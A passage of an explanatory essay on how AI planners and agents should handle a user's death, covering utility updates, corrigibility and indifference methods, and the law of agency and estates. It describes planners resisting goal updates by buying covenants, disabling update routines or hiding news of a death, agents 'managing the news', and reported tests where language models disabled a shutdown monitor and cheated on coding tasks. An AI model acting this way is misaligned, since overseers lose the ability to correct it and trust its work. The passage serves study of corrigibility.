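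One reader took the proposal to mean that the penalty applies only once a person is born, so the planner has no reason to avoid creating her. Sotala hadn't meant this, and the reader had already noticed the flaw in it. Such a planner gives no weight to the early deaths of people who don't exist yet, so it would have no reason to reject a poison that painlessly shortened the lives of children conceived next year. Hibbard's planner has a similar gap between updates, because its list includes only people who are already alive. It will protect those children only if the people on the list, such as Ben, give a low score to a future in which the children die young.

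## Updating the planner after a death, and its reasons to prevent the update

A designer could keep Ada on the planner's list until she dies. A separate routine would then remove her before the planner computed its next plan. Hibbard points out that this gives the planner no reason to cause deaths, since while Ada is alive, her desires still count when the planner scores futures in which she is dead.

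Hibbard nevertheless rejects removal in favour of entering a zero, because he considers removal inconsistent with maximising expected utility. The planner chooses each action to score well under its current utility function, but the routine replaces that function whether or not the replacement scores well under it.

### A covenant on the oak

In the earlier oak example, keeping the tree scored 0.65 and felling it scored 0.45 when the planner used Ada's function. With only Ben on the list, felling it scored 0.80 and keeping it scored 0.40.

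Suppose Ada is ill and the planner expects her to die this year. It can predict that it will have the oak felled once the routine has removed her, and its present function scores that result at 0.45. But it could first buy an irrevocable covenant, a legal restriction that would stop Ben and every later owner from felling the tree. If the fee lowers the average by 0.05, the covenant scores 0.60, so the planner buys it. It would accept any fee that lowers the average by less than 0.20. After Ada's death, the same planner would cancel the covenant and give Ben his light if it could.

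Ada could have bought the covenant with her own money, so the covenant itself isn't sinister. The problem is that the planner has got round the designer's decision that her wishes should stop counting at her death. A planner serving a whole country would have the same reason to act for everyone about to die, and the living could end up with many restrictions that nobody can lift.

Forbidding covenants might not help much. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue that penalizing one kind of resistance leaves the incentive to resist in place, so the system searches for methods the penalty doesn't cover. Ada's planner might encourage a protected species of bat to roost in the oak. It could also disable the removal routine or keep news of her death from reaching it.

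Hibbard's zero doesn't avoid the problem either. The first time his planner relearns people's values after Ada's death, a zero replaces her score for every plan. Felling the oak then scores 0.40 and keeping it scores 0.20, so a planner that foresaw the relearning would have a reason to get the covenant too. Hibbard defines the planner so that relearning happens "without regard to its optimality according to the current utility function". His objection to removal seems to apply equally to this.

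Hibbard returns to the issue in his most developed design, where the planner learns what its actions are worth from a record of past scores that reflects earlier changes in people's values. He thinks this makes the planner less likely to alter its own definition, but acknowledges he has no proof.

### When a planner protects its current goals

The covenant depends on how the planner thinks about its own future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can rewrite themselves. At each step, such an agent acts on the world and also chooses the utility function it will have next. Everitt and colleagues define three types of agent by how they value an action:

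- hedonistic: E[u_next + γ × V(current policy)]
- ignorant: E[u_now + γ × V(current policy)]
- realistic: E[u_now + γ × V(next policy)]

Here E is the expected value, u_now and u_next are the agent's present and next utility functions, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later results. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and V is the value of following it from the next step on. The hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it will have by then. The other two agents use their present function, but only the realistic agent accounts for how a changed function will change its behaviour.

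| Type | If it can rewrite its utility function | In Ada's household |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Gives every possible history the top score | Gains when Ada leaves the list |
| Ignorant | Is indifferent, so may damage itself by accident | Sees no need for a covenant |
| Realistic | Makes only changes that are harmless by its original function | Buys the covenant |

The middle column comes from their theorems, and the last column comes from applying their definitions to Ada. In their own example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, but a realistic agent wouldn't, because it can predict that it would then stop trying to win, and its present utility function rewards winning.

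Hibbard's point about removal therefore holds only for a planner that scores the future with its present function. A hedonistic planner would gain from Ada's death, because it would expect to score the year after her removal at 0.80 instead of 0.65.

Everitt and colleagues treat the realistic agent as the safe one, but they note that it will resist designers who want to correct a mistaken utility function. If its utility function changes as it learns, it will also have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning.

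Their theorems cover only changes that an agent makes to itself, and assume that it knows what those changes will do. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers agents whose reward function a user may change. If such an agent takes this possibility into account when it plans, its only instrumental goal for its reward function can be to preserve that function, under the paper's assumptions. In one example, the agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Ada's planner might similarly avoid anyone who was going to report her death.

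Some philosophers doubt how much formal results of this kind show. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a different set of theorems, about what most possible goals would lead an agent to do, partly because they are little help in predicting how any particular agent will behave. The argument about the covenant starts from one known function, so it doesn't need a claim about most goals, but it does assume that the planner looks ahead and predicts its own update.

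### Compensating the planner for a death

Another approach is to change the planner's scores so that it has nothing to gain or lose from the event. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. An ordinary AI would try to disable the explosives first. Armstrong wants it to value being blown up exactly as much as not being blown up, so that it has no reason to bother. For every world ω in which the event happens, he replaces the utility u with

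v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

U(E₁) is the average utility of the worlds that share the same history up to that moment and in which the event happens, and U(E₀) is the average for those in which it doesn't. The scores of all other worlds don't change.

The formula can correct a planner that removes the dead from its forecasts. In the earlier example, such a planner expected an average of 0.5 if Ada lived and 0.8 if she died. The correction is −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, which brings the score after her death down to 0.5. Armstrong proves that a planner maximising v makes the same decisions before the event however likely the event is, so this planner no longer gains from Ada's death.

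The planner doesn't lose anything from her death either. If calling an ambulance would lower the average from 0.50 to 0.49, the planner leaves her on the floor.

The designer therefore has to value her survival separately, outside the formula. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 to u in every world where Ada lives, the average if she lives rises to 0.6, the correction becomes −0.2, and the two outcomes are equal again. If the designer instead adds the bonus after the correction, survival scores 0.6 and death 0.5, so the planner will accept a loss of up to 0.1 to save her. But somebody has to choose the size of the bonus, and one that is too large will make the planner put Ada on a ventilator she has refused.

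Other ways of making a planner neutral can have the same fault. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a proposal by Thornley for agents that might resist being shut down. The agent compares only histories of the same length, so it won't give anything up to make its own history longer. A designer could similarly have the planner compare only futures in which Ada dies on the same date. The planner would then have no reason to hasten her death, but also none to call the ambulance.

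### Compensating the planner for the update

It seems better to apply the correction to the removal routine, leaving the planner's view of the death itself alone. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, provides a formula for this. An agent with utility function u receives a signal to switch to v. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. When the switch happens, the agent's new utility is

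v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

plus a constant from any earlier switches. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on u before the switch and purely on v afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing it.

Armstrong doesn't discuss the dead, but the formula suits Ada's case well. If the signal goes out only after she dies, she is dead in both expectations, which differ only in whether the routine removes her. The planner fells the oak and scores 0.80 if the routine removes her, and keeps the oak and scores 0.65 if it doesn't. The correction of −0.15 lowers the first score to 0.65, so the planner expects the same score either way.

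Before Ada dies, this planner counts her wish to live and calls the ambulance. It doesn't buy the covenant, because it values the future as though the switch would fail and the planner itself would keep protecting the oak. On that assumption, the future is worth 0.65 without the covenant and 0.60 with it. After Ada dies, the routine removes her and the planner gives Ben his light.

The random device also keeps the formula from dividing zero by zero. Armstrong's 2010 paper warns that this happens if the AI becomes certain the event will occur, because the formula then averages utility over worlds with zero probability. If the event were Ada's death, this could happen as soon as her doctors had given up hope. The tiny chance of a blocked signal means that both averages always exist.

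### What indifference costs

A planner that acts as though its goals will never change can leave things too late. Armstrong shows that it will pass up some utility now for a larger amount later, even if it will no longer pursue that utility by then. Suppose that, by the planner's present utility function, treating the oak's disease today is worth 0.1 and a better treatment next spring is worth 0.2. Ada will probably die this winter, but the planner still waits for spring. If she dies, it will then be working for Ben alone and have no reason to treat the oak, so it will have missed the 0.1 it could have gained today.

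Soares and colleagues examine a similar formula for an agent with a shutdown button, and find that the agent won't accept even the smallest loss to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. In their example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery won't go to the slightest trouble to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. Ada's planner might similarly write a program to look after the garden. If sending the program an updated list of people took any extra effort, the planner wouldn't send it, and the program could go on guarding the oak long after the planner had stopped.

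*Human Control* (2023) reports that a later version, causal indifference, does better on this point. It scores a plan as if something outside the agent's control had set the instruction, so the agent prepares for each possible instruction but has no reason to influence which one it gets. The planner would then have a reason to write a gardening program that could handle Ada's removal.

Soares and colleagues also found that their agent could gain by "managing the news". They imagine a coin worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The formula then values both outcomes at 10, so the agent builds the arm.

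This would be much worse if the compensated event were Ada's death. Suppose she is waiting for a scan. Good news would mean an average of 0.75 for the household and bad news 0.50. Both are equally likely, so the planner expects 0.625. If it arranged for her to go without treatment after bad news, she would survive only after good news. A correction calculated before the scan would then value every outcome at 0.75, so the planner would prefer this plan. Calculating a separate correction for each result, as Armstrong's 2010 formula requires, removes the gain, because her death and her survival would both be worth 0.50 after a bad scan.

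The compensation must also cover the right loss. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive rule that compensates an agent for whatever it expects to receive at the moment it reaches the shutdown button. The agent may still take a detour around the button, because it could expect more by never reaching it. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether. For Ada's planner, the compensation should be based on what it would have expected if no removal signal ever arrived.

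With a suitable correction, the method works in simple simulations. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tested a correction with the same two parts as Armstrong's: one compensates for the utility lost through the change, and the other cancels the utility expected after it. In a toy world where nobody could die, the corrected agent accepted the change and behaved the same way in all five settings, while the uncorrected agent's behaviour varied with the setting.

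### Relearning, uncertainty and short horizons

Designers have other ways to let a planner's goals change, and each treats a death differently.

| Design | Before Ada dies | When she dies | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic relearning | Counts her lasting wishes, and may try to protect them from the next relearning | Stops getting evidence from her | Follows the living, within any limits it set earlier |
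| Uncertain objective | Can ask her what she wants | Learns a new fact but keeps the same objective | Relies on old evidence about her |
| Short horizon | Ignores distant results | Has no long plan to defend | Serves Ben, perhaps with a neglected oak |

Relearning more often doesn't remove the conflict. A planner that relearns every day can predict tomorrow's update as easily as next year's, and Carroll and colleagues' work on influence suggests that it may also try to shape what it will learn. Relearning also needs a rule for who is on the list. Hibbard suggests that the people currently on the list decide by consensus who counts as human at the next step, mainly so that new kinds of beings can be added. If the same procedure covered the dead, only Ben would be left to decide whether Ada stays on the list.

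A planner that is uncertain about its objective treats people's answers as evidence about what it should do, but it can still have a reason to avoid being corrected. Armstrong's 2015 paper describes an agent that thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. If it judges its later actions by its present, evenly split values, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Ada's planner might likewise avoid asking whether she wants the oak to outlive her, because felling it would be the easier way to score well.

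In Armstrong's solution, the agent judges its later actions by the values it will have then, and none of its actions may change the probability it expects to give to any set of values, whatever facts it conditions on. He compares this to the rule that an agent that knows what it will believe tomorrow should believe it today.

This suggests a way to avoid the covenant without compensation. If the planner already knows that Ada's lasting wishes won't count after her death, it shouldn't count them now when it evaluates the garden of 2060. The designer can leave those wishes out of Ada's function from the start and keep only the ones that apply while she is alive. The planner would still protect the oak during her lifetime, because she enjoys it, but it would gain nothing from a covenant, and no routine would need to remove her. Alternatively, the designer could count her lasting wishes both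 before and after she dies. The conflict arises only if the designer wants the planner to care about the oak's distant future until Ada dies and then stop.

But a consistent function doesn't make the planner accept corrections to that function. Soares and colleagues object that an agent uncertain about its values can still resist when its designers find a mistake in how it learns them. In their example, a system that maximises people's inner satisfaction would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. If the designers left out Ada's lasting wishes and later decided that this was wrong, her planner might resist the change.

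Short planning horizons remove much of the planner's reason to resist the update, because a planner that looks only one day ahead won't pay for a covenant that matters next year. But it also won't pay for a slow-acting medicine that Ada needs today.

### Goals that accept updates

Hudson's paper, which he revised in August 2026, tries to keep the advantage of a short horizon without this cost. He calls a goal corrigible if it gives an agent no incentive to avoid updates that arrive through designated channels. His method first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend anything on preventing one. It then rewards each action with

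Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

where Q is the long-run value of the action under the original goal, assuming that the agent refuses, and δ is a small bonus. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, but the reward contains a long-range prediction. For Ada's planner, the values would be:

| Action | Original goal | Hudson's version |
|---|---|---|
| No covenant, refuse the update | 0.65 | 0.65 |
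| Covenant, refuse the update | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Covenant, accept the update | 0.60 | 0.60 + δ |
| No covenant, accept the update | 0.45 | 0.65 + δ |

The planner chooses the last row. Because the predictions come from the original goal, it also still calls the ambulance.

Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal is corrigible and that, under certain conditions, it achieves the original goal as well as the original agent would until someone requests an update. The original goal must not include its own survival as an end in itself. He also tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross a tile that might trigger a shutdown request. The new goal usually led it to do what Hudson intended, while the standard alternatives almost never did. In another, an agent picking fruit had to accept a change in which fruit to pick. Agents with the new goal came closest to the intended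 behaviour, but agents given large rewards for accepting updates did about as well.

He also described such a goal to three language models in their prompts. The models were solving coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in nearly three quarters of cases with the original goal and almost never with the new one, though they cheated about as often with both. This is encouraging evidence that a model can pursue a goal without resisting correction, but each test covered only a single task and involved no long-term plans like a covenant.

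The planner would still buy some covenants under this method. Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage actions that prevent updates when the agent loses nothing by taking them, and that an agent may block an update as a side effect of something else. If the covenant brought a tax refund that raised the average by 0.01 after the fee, the planner would score it at 0.66 + δ and buy it. The score would leave out Ben's later losses from the covenant, because the planner values every action as if Ada were going to stay on the list.

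Accepting updates is also only as safe as the channel they come through. Hudson warns designers to be careful about who can send updates and what those updates can change. If Ben can use the channel, he can report that Ada has died while she is still in hospital, and the planner will remove her and call the tree surgeon.

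## How an AI agent learns of a death and who instructs it afterwards

False reports of a death are probably less common than no report at all. Suppose Ada has an AI agent, an assistant that uses her accounts to act on her behalf. It heats the study on winter evenings, pays the household bills from her bank account and books the tree surgeon each spring. It also stores what she has told it. When she dies, Ben has a funeral to arrange and may not think about the agent for weeks.

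### What the companies tell users

As of late 2026, OpenAI has a procedure for ending a dead user's payments but describes none for handing over her assistant. According to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, relatives can ask the company to stop charges or delete the account, even if they can't get into the user's email. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) contain no rule on a user's death. They forbid Ada to share her login or transfer her rights, so she can't leave Ben her password without breaking them. Paid plans renew until someone cancels them, and OpenAI may close an account for a year of inactivity only if the account is unpaid.

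OpenAI doesn't state on either page whether scheduled tasks stop when the user dies, what happens to her memories if nobody requests deletion, or whether her heirs can read her chats. The terms give users ownership of what they type and of ChatGPT's answers, so the chats may belong to Ada's estate, but OpenAI doesn't explain how anyone would obtain them. Her tasks would presumably keep running until her bank stopped paying. OpenAI may then suspend the account without learning why the payments failed. ChatGPT lets users name a trusted contact, but OpenAI uses this only for safety concerns such as a risk of suicide, according to its page *Being someone's trusted contact*.

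For Claude, Anthropic's *How to get support* offers account deletion, data exports and subscription help to people who can't log in. A relative might be able to use these. According to the personal website veda.ng, estate-planning writers who checked Anthropic's public documents in June 2026 found no procedure for bereaved families and no way to transfer an account. This evidence is second-hand, and Anthropic may have added either one since.

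Google has a more developed system, although Google's *About Inactive Account Manager* doesn't mention its Gemini assistant. Ada can choose how long Google should wait after she stops using her account, and name up to ten people who will then get a message or a copy of her data. Google judges activity by signs such as logins, Gmail use and check-ins from an Android phone. This could fail if she has an AI agent that opens her Gmail every week to look for bills, because the agent might keep her account active for years after her death.

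Her relatives can also apply to Google directly. Google's *Submit a request regarding a deceased user's account* explains that the company never gives out passwords and can't hand over an account's contents once it has agreed to close the account. If Ben asks Google to close Ada's account before requesting its contents, any emails she wrote about the oak may be lost.

Chatbot records may be even easier to delete. In *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025) put requests about dead users to ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app. ChatGPT indicated that anyone with access to the account could delete the chats and memories without proof of death, though it refused to disclose personal data or impersonate the dead person. Replika disclosed sensitive information and agreed to the impersonation. These results are preliminary and cover only two products, and a chatbot can be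 wrong about its own platform. But if ChatGPT was right, Ben could use Ada's tablet to delete the best evidence of what she wanted.

### What three weeks of silence means

Without a report, the agent has to work from Ada's silence. Suppose her chance of dying in any three-week period is 0.3%, which matches the 95% yearly survival rate in the earlier example. Suppose also that while she is alive, she is silent for that long 2% of the time, because of holidays or illness. Then

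P(dead | three silent weeks) = 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.997 × 0.02) ≈ 0.13

Out of 1,000 users like Ada, about 3 would have died and 20 would be alive but silent. The formula treats users who died as silent for the whole period. Someone who died in the second week would probably have used the agent in the first, so the 13% estimate is, if anything, too high.

The probability that a silent user has died depends heavily on the user. For a 30-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying each year, the probability after the same three-week silence is only about 0.3%. If Ada, while alive, left the agent unused in 30% of three-week periods, the probability for her would be 1%.

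Three more weeks of silence would not settle whether Ada has died, because absences tend to continue. A woman who has spent three weeks in hospital may well spend another three there, and one who has switched to a different assistant may never come back. If each three-week silence were independent of the last, a living Ada would be silent for six weeks only 0.04% of the time, and the probability of death would be 94%. Because the silences are not independent, the table uses more cautious guesses.

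| Length of silence | Chance of dying in that time | Chance of silence if alive | Probability that she is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.3% | 2% | 13% |
| 6 weeks | 0.6% | 0.5% | 55% |
| 12 weeks | 1.2% | 0.2% | 86% |

Silence is therefore useful evidence of death, but it is rarely enough on its own. It is much weaker evidence that Ada's wishes have changed, as the missed payments to the tree surgeon showed.

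### Stopping too early and too late

Let E be the loss from stopping a task if Ada is alive, and L the loss from continuing it if she is dead. The agent should stop when the probability of death exceeds E / (E + L). This threshold differs from task to task, as some invented figures show:

| Task | E | L | Stop above | After which silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating the study | £2 | £25 | 7% | 3 weeks |
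| Booking the tree surgeon | £1,200 | £400 | 75% | 12 weeks |
| Paying the house insurance | £600 | £30 | 95% | None of those above |

If the agent wrongly turns the heating off, Ada comes home to a cold study and turns it on again, but if it wrongly stops the insurance, she may come home to a burst pipe and no cover. An agent that used a single setting for "the user is dead" to make both decisions would get at least one of them wrong. The £400 for the tree surgeon is a loss only if Ada had no lasting wish for the oak, or if such wishes don't count.

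The agent could also do something less disruptive than stopping, such as messaging Ada or calling someone she named in advance. Suppose a contact reports 80% of deaths promptly and wrongly reports the death of 1 in 1,000 living users who have gone silent. A report then multiplies the odds of death by 800, which raises the probability from 13% to about 99%.

A report of a death is weaker evidence if the contact stands to gain from it. If Ben does, and people in his position report falsely in 1 case out of 50, his report multiplies the odds by only 40, which raises the probability of death to about 86%. That would be high enough to justify turning off the heating, but not to justify letting Ben cut down the oak.

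Companies that hold valuable accounts usually ask for documents, which take longer to provide than a phone call but are harder to fake. Apple checks legal papers before it helps relatives with a dead person's account. GitHub's *Deceased User Policy* allows requests from next of kin and from a successor the user chose beforehand.

Hu and Long's speculative design combines several kinds of evidence that a user has died. Anyone may claim that the user has died, but must put up money to do so. Registries, human witnesses and a longer silence from the user all strengthen the claim. The weaker the evidence, the longer others have to challenge the claim, and any authenticated sign of life from the user cancels the process. The user also decides in advance which kind of death counts, such as brain death or legal death. Ada could therefore settle for herself some of the borderline cases that philosophers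 disagree about.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), another speculative design, describes hypothetical attacks on such a system. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living woman dead, then take over her agents. Someone who profits from a dead owner's agents could hide her death. If valuable agents pass automatically to someone else when a particular person dies, the system also rewards murder. Requiring several independent witnesses and delaying transfers makes false reports harder to profit from, but does little to deter murder, because the death would be real. Ada's agent is worth less to a thief than a company's would be, but Ben could profit from a false report without selling it.

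### When a human agent's authority ends

Courts have faced the same problem with human agents. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. Suppose Ada authorises her gardener to hire a tree surgeon, then dies on Tuesday. On Wednesday the gardener, who doesn't know she has died, signs a contract in her name. Does her estate have to pay?

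It probably does under the current American summary of the common law, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under section 3.07(2), a principal's death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. As against the tree surgeon, the authority also ends when he has notice of the death.

*Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* quotes the harsher rule of the previous Restatement, under which the principal's death ended the agent's authority without notice to the agent, with some exceptions. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, an 1889 New York case, the court held an agent's act void because the principal had already died, although the other party didn't know. American states have since written their own rules. Under California's *Civil Code section 2356*, the principal's death ends most agencies, but a genuine deal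 binds the heirs if the other party didn't actually know of the death.

English common law is close to the older American rule. In *Blades v Free* (1829), a man died abroad, and a woman who had been living with him kept ordering goods before the news arrived. The court held that his estate didn't have to pay for goods ordered after his death. For written powers of attorney, the Powers of Attorney Act 1971 softened this rule by protecting agents and third parties who didn't know of the death.

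The American notice rule suits an AI agent better than the older one, because no system can stop at the moment of a death it hasn't detected. The Restatement's definition of notice includes facts that a person has reason to know, as well as those she actually knows. An agent that reads Ada's email might therefore have notice as soon as a letter of condolence arrives, even if its software doesn't recognise the letter as one. A 13% probability of death based on silence probably wouldn't count as notice.

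Under section 3.09, an agent's authority for a particular task also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to it. If nobody has entered the study for three weeks, a sensible human housekeeper would turn the heating down without first deciding whether Ada was dead.

A Michigan court held in 2004 that actions an agent had completed before the principal died remained effective (*In re Capuzzi Estate*). If the gardener had signed the contract on Monday, Ada's death on Tuesday wouldn't have cancelled it. The developers of an AI agent therefore need a record of when it completed each step.

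### Who takes over

Who should instruct the agent depends on Ada's condition. If she falls into a coma, it may be someone she authorised to act for her in a document called a power of attorney. An ordinary power usually ends when she loses the capacity to decide for herself, but a durable power (in England and Wales, a lasting power) continues until her death. If Ben holds a durable power, he could have the agent pay her hospital bills on Monday, but he would have no continuing authority once he learned that she had died on Tuesday.

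Next, the executor named in Ada's will takes over to collect her property, pay her debts and distribute what remains. In England and Wales, the executor's authority comes from the will and begins at death, though banks often want to see a court's confirmation first. In the United States, a court generally has to appoint the executor. If there is no will, the court appoints someone to do a similar job. Either way, there may be weeks in which nobody can easily give the agent instructions.

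Ada's instructions to the agent don't by themselves bind her executor. In England and Wales, a will normally has to be in writing, signed, and witnessed by two people. A chat message saying "Look after the oak when I'm gone" is in writing, but it isn't signed or witnessed. The executor may treat it as evidence of what she wanted, but can't spend the beneficiaries' money on the tree without their consent or authority from the will.

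Getting access to the agent is a separate problem. Most American states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law from 2015. It gives priority to what the user chose in a provider's own tool for deciding who gets access, such as Google's, then to her will, and then to the provider's terms of service. The executor can read the contents of her messages only if she consented, and may not use the account to impersonate her. If the executor let the agent keep emailing the tree surgeon in Ada's name, that might break the rule against impersonation. The Act was written with email and social media in mind, so it is unclear how courts would apply it to an assistant's stored memories.

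Privacy law gives the family little help. Van Kempen and colleagues point out that the rights to access or delete personal data generally belong to living people. They propose that heirs should control a dead user's data and that companies should use it only for purposes she agreed to.

### Does agency law apply to an AI agent?

Ada's AI agent is probably not an agent in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents under common law, and instead uses agency law to analyse the problems they cause. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software, unlike a human agent, doesn't agree to act under the principal's control.

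*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment in the Restatement that the principal must keep the capacity to assess the agent's work, give it instructions and revoke its authority. Ada can do none of these things once she is dead, so even if courts accepted software as an agent, it couldn't remain hers. Someone else would have to become its principal, or it would have to act under a will or a trust.

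The agent's developer is an awkward candidate to instruct it after Ada's death. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, developers, toolmakers and users all shape what an AI agent does, whereas the law assumes one principal and one agent. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent after selling it but fall outside the categories that would give them duties. While Ada was alive, she could notice that influence and cancel her subscription. After her death, the developer may be the only party able to change what the agent does, and it earns money for as long as the subscription runs.

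### Four ways to hand over

A developer could have the agent stop at once, preserve Ada's assets, carry out the instructions she left for after her death, or act on her inferred wishes if an executor approves.

| Design | Heating | Bills | The oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Off | All payments stop, including the insurance | No treatment |
| Preserve assets only | Low enough to save money, high enough to protect the pipes | Insurance and utilities continue, magazines don't | Urgent treatment, no felling |
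| Explicit instructions | Off, unless she left an instruction | Those she listed | Treatment if she provided for it |
| Inferred wishes under review | The agent recommends turning it off | It recommends which to keep | It presents the evidence and the executor decides |

Stopping at once is closest to the traditional law and the easiest to program. It also keeps the agent from acting again on an old guess. But Ben still lives in the house, and he might not learn that the agent had been paying for the electricity until the supplier threatened to cut it off. If the report of Ada's death were false, this design would do the most immediate damage, because she would lose her insurance while in hospital.

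An agent that only preserves assets does much less harm if the report is false, since Ada can reverse nearly everything it does. It could therefore switch to this mode on fairly weak evidence, before anyone has seen a death certificate. The law has a loose precedent in agency of necessity, which can arise without the principal's consent, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The traditional example is a ship's captain who sells a rotting cargo because he can't reach its owner. It can be hard to decide what counts as preservation. Treating a diseased oak protects part of the garden, but to Ben, who wants the light, it may look more like taking Ada's side. A limit of, say, 90 days and a cap on spending would stop preservation from turning into permanent management.

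Carrying out explicit instructions respects what Ada asked for and doesn't require guessing what she wanted. But people may ask for things that are hard to do well. One participant in Hu and Long's project wanted an agent to retouch their social media photos where necessary so that they looked good forever. Instructions also go out of date, as Ada's would if the trunk became hollow and schoolchildren began walking under the tree. In Hu and Long's design, no relative, court or company can intervene once the agent has started. They acknowledge this drawback with the example of Franz Kafka, whose novel *The Trial* can be read today because his friend Max Brod refused his request to burn his manuscripts.

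The last design makes the most use of what the agent has learned. The agent could show the executor that Ada paid the tree surgeon four years running, left money for the oak's upkeep and once mentioned her grandchildren climbing it. It should show these records alongside its estimate that she probably wanted the oak to outlive her, because the executor can't check the estimate without them. The executor's review makes someone accountable for the decision, but it may not make the decision much more accurate, given how poorly relatives predict patients' choices. A busy executor may also approve whatever the agent recommends.

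Ben may well be the executor, and he may inherit the garden too. Courts can remove an executor who abuses the position, but they can't restore an oak that has already been felled. Ada could name somebody else to review decisions about the tree, and the developer could require that person's approval before the agent helps with anything irreversible. This would prevent the agent from arranging the felling, but if Ben owned the garden and no covenant or trust protected the tree, he could still hire a tree surgeon himself.

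The agent can also use these designs in sequence. It could preserve Ada's assets when it first suspects that she has died, carry out her valid instructions once the executor has proof, and offer its inferences only on matters those instructions don't cover. The executor's job usually ends when the estate has gone to the beneficiaries, perhaps a year or two after the death, while an oak may need care for another century. If Ada wants someone to instruct the agent for that long, she has to set up a trust and name its trustees while she is alive, and the law may limit how long the trust lasts.
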